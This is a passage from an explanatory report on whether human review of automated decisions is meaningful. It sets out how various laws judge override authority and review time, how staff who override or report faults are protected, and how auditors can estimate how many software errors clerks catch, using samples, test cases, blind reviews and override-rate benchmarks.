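Under the approval rule, a clerk and the manager can together change any result, but the manager sees only the cases that clerks refer. Suppose 5% of results are wrong, and the clerks propose changes to 40% of the wrong results and 2% of the correct ones. Each clerk then refers about 42 cases a week. At five minutes each, the referrals from ten clerks take the manager 35 hours, so she has no time to look at the other 96% of cases. Each of those is seen only by a clerk, who cannot change the result alone.

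The office could reply that the clerk's power to refer a case is enough authority. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA’s guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* gives this reply some support. It reports that the Spanish regulator asks whether the person has the authority, or an assigned task, that allows them to modify the decision. The reply is stronger if the manager nearly always agrees to the clerk's requests, and weak if the manager refuses most of them or takes weeks to answer.

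The two-minute limit is harder to defend, because a clerk without time to read the file cannot consider all the relevant data. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. In one of the report's examples, advisers had the authority to override a system's classifications, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from their organisation often prevented them from intervening effectively.

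The table shows how the tests in each set of rules would apply if the office were in a place or business that those rules cover. The entries are judgements, since no court or regulator has ruled on an office exactly like this one.

| Rules | Manager's approval | Two minutes a case | If the office fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Doubtful for cases the manager never sees | Probably fails | Must have a contract, law or consent that permits automated decisions, plus safeguards |
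| UK Act | Doubtful, as under the GDPR | Probably fails | Must provide safeguards and meet the tighter limits on health data |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Could pass if the manager is the overseer and can monitor every case | No minimum, but perhaps too little support | Breaches Article 26 |
| Canadian directive, levels III and IV | Probably passes | No minimum | Breaches the directive |
| M-25-21 | Probably passes | Depends on what the agency considers suitable | Must fix the oversight, get a waiver or stop using the system |
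| California, for a private lender | Probably fails for cases the manager never sees | Probably fails | Must give notice, explanations and an opt-out or appeal |
| EU Platform Work Directive, for a delivery app | Fails if the clerk is the overseer | Doubtful, because the app needs enough staff | Faces penalties once national law applies |
| New South Wales administrative law | Fails if the law gives the discretion to the clerk | Fails if she simply adopts the result | The decision may be unlawful |

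The approval rule fares worst in New South Wales if the law gives the discretion to the clerk. Miller points out that an official with discretion can't let someone else dictate the decision, so the manager's veto would be unlawful however carefully she used it. If the law gave the discretion to the manager instead, she would have to consider every case herself, and she doesn't have time to do that.

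The consequences differ too. An office that fails the GDPR test can still use the software legally if it admits that its decisions are automated and meets the conditions for that. Doing so may use its clerks' time better than two-minute checks. Ten clerks have 360 hours a week, enough to spend 12 minutes on each of 1,800 cases, or one in six. If a law authorised automated decisions with proper safeguards, the office could let the software decide the simple awards and have clerks with full override powers review refusals and cuts. The office would then avoid giving the public the false assurance that Green objects to, that a person has checked every case.

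### Protection for staff who override

Unlike the rules discussed so far, the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), specifically protects staff from punishment for an honest override. It applies only to companies that organise work through apps, and covers systems that assign jobs to couriers and drivers, set their pay or suspend their accounts. The staff who oversee these systems must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. The company may not dismiss or discipline them, or otherwise treat them badly, for doing this work.

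"Otherwise treat them badly" could cover more than formal discipline. Reviewers who were denied bonuses for reinstating too many suspended drivers could argue that the company was punishing them for overriding. The directive does not directly address bonus targets of this kind, so national courts may have to decide whether they count as bad treatment.

The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review and must get a written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it, or pay compensation if that is impossible. The company must also take the steps needed to prevent similar decisions, including changing the system or ending its use if appropriate. It is unusual for one person's successful complaint to create a duty to deal with a system fault.

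Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that eight countries had not published a draft law by late November. One was Germany, where the chamber that represents the states had asked the federal government in September to present a bill soon. That request was not binding, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

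The delay matters to reviewers because an individual generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until it is written into national law. The European Commission can take late countries to court, but some employers' groups want it to rewrite parts of the directive instead. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that on the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively".

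The directive would do nothing for a benefits clerk even if every country adopted it. The European Parliament's employment committee voted 41 to 6 to recommend legislation on automated management in companies generally, including a guarantee of human supervision, according to heise online's *Labor Law*. That legislation would mainly help workers managed by software. An agency that wants its staff to override automated decisions without fear will have to promise them protection in its policies or in an agreement with their union.

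### Whistleblowing deadlines

The EU Whistleblower Directive comes closest to requiring the reporting channel that Marsh runs. Organisations with at least 50 workers must normally have an internal channel, with an impartial person or department to follow up reports. The organisation must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. It may not retaliate against employees or contractors who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true.

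The assessor sent the report about blank night-time answers on 3 March, so these deadlines would fall on 10 March and, at the latest, 10 June. Marsh had promised a reply by 17 March. If 20 new applicants a week have a blank in that field, about 40 would go through the system by Marsh's deadline and about 280 by the directive's final one. Feedback can simply state what the organisation plans to do, so the fault may continue even after a reply that arrives on time.

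The directive's limited scope is a bigger problem. It protects reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety, consumer protection and personal data, although member states can extend it. National rules on care hours are not on the list. The assessor only wanted to report that a form looked wrong. She might argue that recording a blank as "no help needed" breaches the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. She may be right, but she would need a lawyer to confirm it.

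Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. It is of little use to a benefits clerk before December 2027, because the duties on high-risk systems have been postponed until then and her agency cannot breach them before they apply. Governments have been slow to adopt the Whistleblower Directive. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay, according to Human Rights Watch.

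### Why staff reports fall between the laws

None of the instruments described here clearly requires a channel where staff can report that the software seems faulty and get an answer even if they have no reason to suspect a breach of the law, though several come close.

The Platform Work Directive requires "effective reporting channels" as part of protecting workers' safety and health, including from violence and harassment. A courier could use such a channel to report that the app pushes her to ride dangerously, but a reviewer who notices that the app misreads locations and suspends honest couriers may have no right to use it. The company must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, but a fault that began just after one evaluation could last nearly two years if nobody complained.

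Article 26 of the AI Act requires an organisation to monitor its high-risk systems. If it has reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. This is close to a legal duty to use the power to stop a system. But the organisation may never learn of the danger if the clerks who see the wrong results have nobody to tell. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* makes the related criticism that the two laws don't integrate the people who oversee a system into its governance.

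M-25-21 calls for agencies to take feedback from end users and the public where appropriate. A caseworker may count as an end user, but the memorandum does not require agencies to reply to her. California requires businesses to involve employees who handle personal data in assessing the risks of processing it. Those employees could help identify a fault if the assessment happens at the right time. Canada's directive requires monitoring of results but does not specify how staff should contribute.

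The gap probably arose because these laws developed to address other problems. Data-protection law grew out of the rights of the person affected, much of the AI Act follows product-safety law in placing most duties on manufacturers, and whistleblower law covers wrongdoing. A clerk who notices an honest mistake in the software is neither the person affected nor the manufacturer, and in most cases has not witnessed wrongdoing.

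An agency can fill the gap by treating the Whistleblower Directive as a minimum and using one form for both kinds of report. The assessor describes what looks wrong, and the recipient decides whether it may also break the law. If so, the recipient counts the legal deadlines from the day the report arrived and tells the assessor how the law protects her. The agency should promise the same protection for every honest report, because the assessor cannot know in advance whether a fault she notices is also illegal.

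## Checking that errors are being caught

An agency can give its staff the power to override, the time to use it and a promise of protection, and still not know whether they catch errors. A low override rate can mean that the software is nearly always right, that staff see errors they can't change, or that they have stopped looking for them.

### What a low override rate can mean

Suppose an agency's staff change 60 of 10,000 results a month, or 0.6%, the rate reported in the Polish job centres. To find out why the rate is so low, the agency has to examine a random sample of the results that nobody changed. If the sample contains almost no errors, the software is accurate and staff have little to correct. If it contains many, the agency needs to find out whether staff noticed them.

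Staff can record a disagreement with a result even when they do not override it. Many recorded disagreements and few overrides suggest that a rule, a long form or a manager is stopping staff from overriding results. If both numbers are low, staff are probably missing the errors, though some may have decided that recording disagreements is pointless.

Staff can also miss errors because they never had the relevant information. The agency can test for this by giving a fresh reviewer exactly what the clerk could see. If the reviewer misses the same errors, the agency should change what the screen shows, because more training won't help.

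| Reason for few overrides | Errors in unchanged results | Disagreements staff record | Errors staff notice in test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software | Few | Few | Most |
| Forbidden or costly override | Many | Many | Most |
| Staff have stopped looking | Many | Few | Few, but a fresh reviewer finds more |
| Screen lacks the information | Many | Few | Few, and a fresh reviewer does no better |

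A high correction rate is as hard to interpret as a low one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections don't necessarily mean good oversight. It recommends reading individual cases as well as tracking corrections, reasons and review time.

The UK regulator, the ICO, also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its results, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A clerk who agrees with accurate software 99.4% of the time has done nothing wrong if she can show what she checked.

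### An audit of 10,000 decisions

In this invented audit, reviewers examine all 60 overrides and find that 45 were right. They also draw 400 results at random from the 9,940 that staff left alone, and find 12 errors, or 3%. At that rate, about 298 errors passed through unchanged:

catch rate = 45 / (45 + 298) = 13%

Staff were right in 45 of their 60 overrides (75%), but they left nearly seven in eight of the software's errors in place. An auditor who looked only at the overrides would have missed this larger problem. Even if the other 15 overrides replaced correct results, overriding still reduced the number of errors from about 343 to 313.

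The 3% estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 12 errors. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1.6% to 5.2%, so staff missed between about 159 and 517 errors and caught between about 8% and 22% of the total. Even at 22%, they miss more than three-quarters of the errors, so the sample is big enough to show that the safeguard is weak, but it is too small to show whether a new screen has raised the catch rate from 13% to 20%.

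Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many reviews. If 1,600 results had the same 3% error rate, the interval would be about 2.2% to 4.0%, and the catch rate would lie between 10% and 17%. At 11 minutes a file, 400 reviews take 73 hours and 1,600 take 293. The agency could spread the larger sample over four months, but a fault that began in the last month would be harder to detect.

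It can also review more of the results that are most likely to be wrong. For example, 2,000 of the unchanged results might be refusals or cuts with an 11% error rate, while the other 7,940 have a 1% error rate. Drawing 180 cases from the refusals and cuts and 220 from the rest would give about the same precision as drawing 570 from all 9,940. The auditor must then weight each group's error rate by the size of the group, or the overall rate will come out far too high.

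Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly fault 1% of correct results, about four of the 12 supposed errors are actually correct results, and the catch rate is closer to 18%. A second reviewer should check every supposed error, along with some of the results that the first reviewer passed.

The audit should also record how serious each error was and how long it lasted. A benefits office should respond differently to 12 errors of a few pounds each than to 12 errors that each leave someone without care. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI in their own research keep similar records of the share of sampled outputs with defects and the time until somebody found them, both broken down by severity.

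An agency cannot count these reviews as human involvement in the decisions themselves. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a law firm's summary, explains that the ICO's draft guidance requires a person to be involved every time, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

### Test cases with known errors

An agency can place a case with a known error in a clerk's queue, see whether she corrects it, and withdraw the case before anything takes effect. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems, lists a similar option called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation uses deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful.

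If clerks correct 20 of 40 test errors, their catch rate on the test is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 66%. The audit found a catch rate of 13% for real errors. Both figures could be accurate, because people who write test cases tend to choose errors that a careful reader can find in the file, while real errors may leave no trace there. Cases taken from successful appeals have a related weakness, since somebody has already found those errors. A burst of test cases also makes errors more common than usual, which may make clerks more alert.

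The queue should include test cases in which the system's result is correct. Without them, a clerk who overrides everything gets a perfect score. Managers should tell staff that tests take place and should not use them to rank individuals, because a clerk who fears a trap may start changing results to be safe. The tests are most useful for comparisons, such as how similar clerks handle the same cases on the old screen and the new one.

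### Reviews by someone who has not seen the result

In a blind review, the reviewer gets the file without the software's result and works out her own answer. She can't defer to a result she hasn't seen, so automation bias should have less effect. But she usually sees only the file, while the clerk may have met the applicant.

Two competent people can also score the same case differently. In *Objective Prison Classification*, a guide for American prison agencies, Hardyman and Austin (2021) recommend having a second staff member re-score a random sample of custody assessments. They consider a system reliable if the two raters agree on at least 80% of individual item scores and 90% of final custody levels. They also cite a study of a Pennsylvania parole risk tool in which two raters agreed on the risk level only 71% of the time.

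Even at 90% agreement, 400 blind reviews would produce about 40 disagreements between competent people, more than three times the 12 errors in the audit. A third person should therefore examine the facts of each disagreement before the agency decides whether it was an error. High agreement can also be misleading when most cases fall into one category. Two clerks who assigned people at random, each putting 90% in the same category, would agree 82% of the time.

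Reviewers need to judge each case against the law and the facts. If they follow the same internal rules as the software, they will repeat any defect in those rules, as the Australian employment department's checks did with the unlawful cancellations.

### Outcomes of overridden cases

Lenders can often see how an override turned out, but only if it approved the applicant. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* defines a low-side override as one that treats an applicant more favourably than the algorithm did, and a high-side override as one that treats her less favourably. A bank that approves an applicant below its cut-off score will learn whether she repays, but if it refuses an applicant above the cut-off, it never finds out whether she would have repaid.

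FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), from an American bank regulator's examination manual, describes how lenders try to fill this gap when they build a scoring model. They make assumptions about how rejected applicants would have performed, because lending to them just to improve the model would cost too much. Estimating the harm from high-side overrides would require similar assumptions.

Whether overrides look good or bad can also depend on the comparison group. Suppose a model predicts from their scores that 10% of a bank's low-side borrowers will default, and 8% do, compared with 4% of all the bank's borrowers. The overrides look poor compared with the average borrower, but if the model's forecast was right, staff seem to have picked the better risks among applicants with similar scores.

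Outcomes are harder to interpret in home care. If an assessor increases a woman's care hours and she doesn't fall, the extra help may have prevented a fall, or she may have been fine without it.

### Differences between teams and groups

If 12 teams share the 60 monthly overrides, they average five each. Even if the teams differ only by chance, there is a roughly 60% chance that at least one will have either no more than one override or at least ten. Managers should therefore use several months of figures and compare only teams with similar cases. A team with many overrides may be careless, or it may handle the cases that a system fault affects.

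The agency should also compare error rates between the groups of people affected, but an ordinary sample is often too small for this. If a tenth of applicants need an interpreter, a sample of 400 will include about 40 of them. At a 3% error rate, there is a 30% chance that those 40 cases will contain no errors, so the agency should sample more cases from this group. If staff override more often in favour of one group, they may be biased, or they may be correcting a bias in the software. The agency can tell which by comparing each group's error rate before and after overrides.

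### What appeals can add

Appeal figures can't measure the share of errors being caught, because most people never appeal. Appeals may fall only because fewer people know the procedure or more fear the consequences of using it, which is why *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* advises against judging an objection process by the number of cases it receives.

Successful appeals can still help an agency learn why staff missed an error. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE, found that the Department for Work and Pensions had three tiers of quality checks but no apparent process for understanding why its decisions were frequently overturned on appeal. For each successful appeal, an agency could ask whether the clerk had the deciding fact, noticed it and could have changed the result. The answers would show which factor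 in the catch-rate product is weakest.

### How banks monitor overrides

The Basel Framework, a set of international banking standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), has rules on overrides for banks that use their own credit ratings to work out how much capital they need. These banks must monitor cases where staff have overruled a model's rating, left out a variable or altered an input. They must also name the people who approve overrides and track separately how the overridden cases perform.

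That list should include altered inputs, because an agency that counts only changed results will miss an assessor who invents a condition to raise someone's hours.

European guidelines go further. Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, which reproduces text from the European Banking Authority, says banks should monitor override rates separately for each lending segment and improve the model where overrides are common. They should also regularly assess the model's performance before and after overrides. If its predictions have become significantly worse because of overrides, the bank must correct how staff use overrides. An agency could likewise compare the error rate of the software's original results with that of the final decisions.

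None of these Basel or European rules gives a normal override rate. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires banks to set their own limits on how often and how far staff override models, and to recalibrate or replace any model that staff override frequently and materially. Under that rule, frequent overrides count as evidence against the model. That is a reasonable starting point, but the model may be sound and the staff overconfident.

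American regulators have become less prescriptive. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), contains no expected override rate. It encourages banks to compare models' outputs with real outcomes and to use feedback from the people who work with the models. It does not cover simple rule-based software, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models at the same time, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

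Lenders have nevertheless believed in a numerical limit. In an undated answer to a reader, the trade site BankersOnline reported "word on the street" that examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a national bank regulator, looked for possible discrimination when overrides exceeded 10%. The site added that the figure was not in the written procedures and was not a safe rule. This is hearsay, but it shows how a quota can arise without anybody setting one, because a lender at 9.8% who believes the rumour has a reason to refuse the next override even if it is justified.

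### The expected range in prisons

In prison classification, staff score each prisoner on a form that produces a custody level, which they can override. Hardyman and Austin give a "general standard" under which discretionary overrides determine 5% to 15% of custody levels, with about half raising the level and half lowering it. They warn that staff who misuse overrides make decisions inconsistent, and that staff who rarely override may not be using their professional judgement.

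The guide cites no study alongside these figures. It draws on two decades of work with prison agencies, so the range probably reflects experience with well-run systems. The range is therefore a useful prompt for an audit, but it doesn't show that overrides within it are more accurate than those outside it.

A minimum override rate of 5% would be harmful in the audit example. Staff would have to make 500 overrides a month when only about 343 results are wrong. Even if they caught every error, they would also have to change about 157 correct results.

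Requiring staff to balance upward and downward overrides can do similar damage. Hardyman and Austin explain that most American classification systems were designed for men, and that such systems tend to give women too high a custody level. Some agencies used overrides to lower women's levels until they could develop separate criteria. If a form places 150 of 1,000 women too high and none too low, staff who catch every error will make 150 overrides, all downward. If they had to split those overrides evenly, they would correct 75 women's levels and wrongly raise 75 women who had been placed correctly, so there would still be 150 errors.

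Some systems are far outside the range. The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population*, which covers February 2024, includes a group of 3,399 prisoners. Of these, 1,610 scored at Level I, the lowest level, on the form, but the department placed only 164 people there, so it must have moved about nine in ten of those 1,610 to a higher level.

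The figures don't separate discretionary overrides, which staff choose to make, from mandatory ones, where a policy sets the level regardless of the score. The 5% to 15% standard covers only discretionary overrides, so New Mexico's staff may have stayed within it. An auditor should count the two kinds separately, because retraining staff won't change the policies behind mandatory overrides.

A range is therefore better used to choose which offices to audit first than as a target.

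### Measuring the reporting channel

Audits of individual cases don't show whether staff report system faults. Five measures can help, though which to use and how to interpret them are matters of judgement.

Auditors can use the number of reports per hundred staff to find offices that aren't reporting errors. If offices using the same software usually send 100 reports a month per hundred staff, and an office of 20 sends none, the auditor should visit it and ask why. Many reports about a single rule can suggest a problem with that rule, but a rise in reports across an office could mean either more faults or more trust in the reporting channel.

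Measures of reply time should include reports that are still open. If the recipient answers 80 of 100 reports in five days and leaves 20 difficult ones unanswered for two months, the average for answered reports is still five days. The share answered by the promised date, 80% or less in this case, is harder to inflate.

The share of reports leading to a change has no ideal value. If it is close to zero, staff may misunderstand the software, or whoever receives the reports may have no power to get the software changed. If it is close to 100%, staff are probably not reporting suspicions they can't prove. The agency should count several reports of the same fault as one, so that a single common complaint doesn't dominate the figure.

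To calculate the share of known faults that staff reported first, the agency lists every fault it confirmed in a year and who first reported it. If staff were the first to report six of 20 faults, the share is 30%. The agency should then ask whether staff could have seen the other 14, since some faults, like the unlawful Australian cancellations, look normal to the people handling the cases. The list leaves out faults that nobody has found. A fairer test is to take the faults that audits uncovered and check how many of those faults staff had already reported, much as the American inspector general did with harm in hospitals. The agency should also record the time between the first wrong decision and the first report.

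The agency can use an anonymous survey to ask people who used the channel whether they would use it again, and to ask everyone else whether they saw a fault and didn't report it. Low response rates make the results uncertain. If 50 of the 100 people who used the channel answer and 40 say yes, the agency might announce that 80% would use it again, but the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on the 50 who didn't answer.

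### A checklist for an auditor

The ICO toolkit recommends several of these checks, including a log of overrides and the reasons for them, a written sampling method, error tolerances and manageable caseloads. The others follow from the failures and calculations described above.

| Check | What to examine | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Power to override | The written rule, the software's settings and what staff believe they may do | The three differ |
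| Time | Minutes available per case and minutes needed to read a file | Staff cannot read the file in the time they have |
| Override log | A sample of reasons, including those for altered entries | Blank or identical reasons; no record of altered entries |
| Sampling plan | Sample size, method and tolerable error rate, all set in advance | The system's owner chose the cases |
| Unchanged results | A random sample, with the catch rate and its interval | The agency reviews only overrides |
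| Severity | Harm done by each error and how long it lasted | One total for trivial and serious errors |
| Missed errors | Whether staff lacked information, failed to notice or could not act | Every miss recorded as "human error" |
| Test cases and blind reviews | Mix of correct and wrong results; how reviewers settle disagreements | Only obvious errors; every disagreement counted as an error |
| Teams and groups | Error rates before and after overrides, over several months | Conclusions from a handful of cases |
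| Outcomes and appeals | Overridden cases against similar ones; reasons for successful appeals | No one passes the reasons on to staff or the system's owner |
| Targets | Performance goals and expected ranges | Staff lose or gain by their override rate |
| Reporting channel | The five measures, including unanswered reports | Silent offices; reports with no reply |
| Response | Who received the last audit, what they decided and when they last tested the off switch | No named person had to act on the findings |
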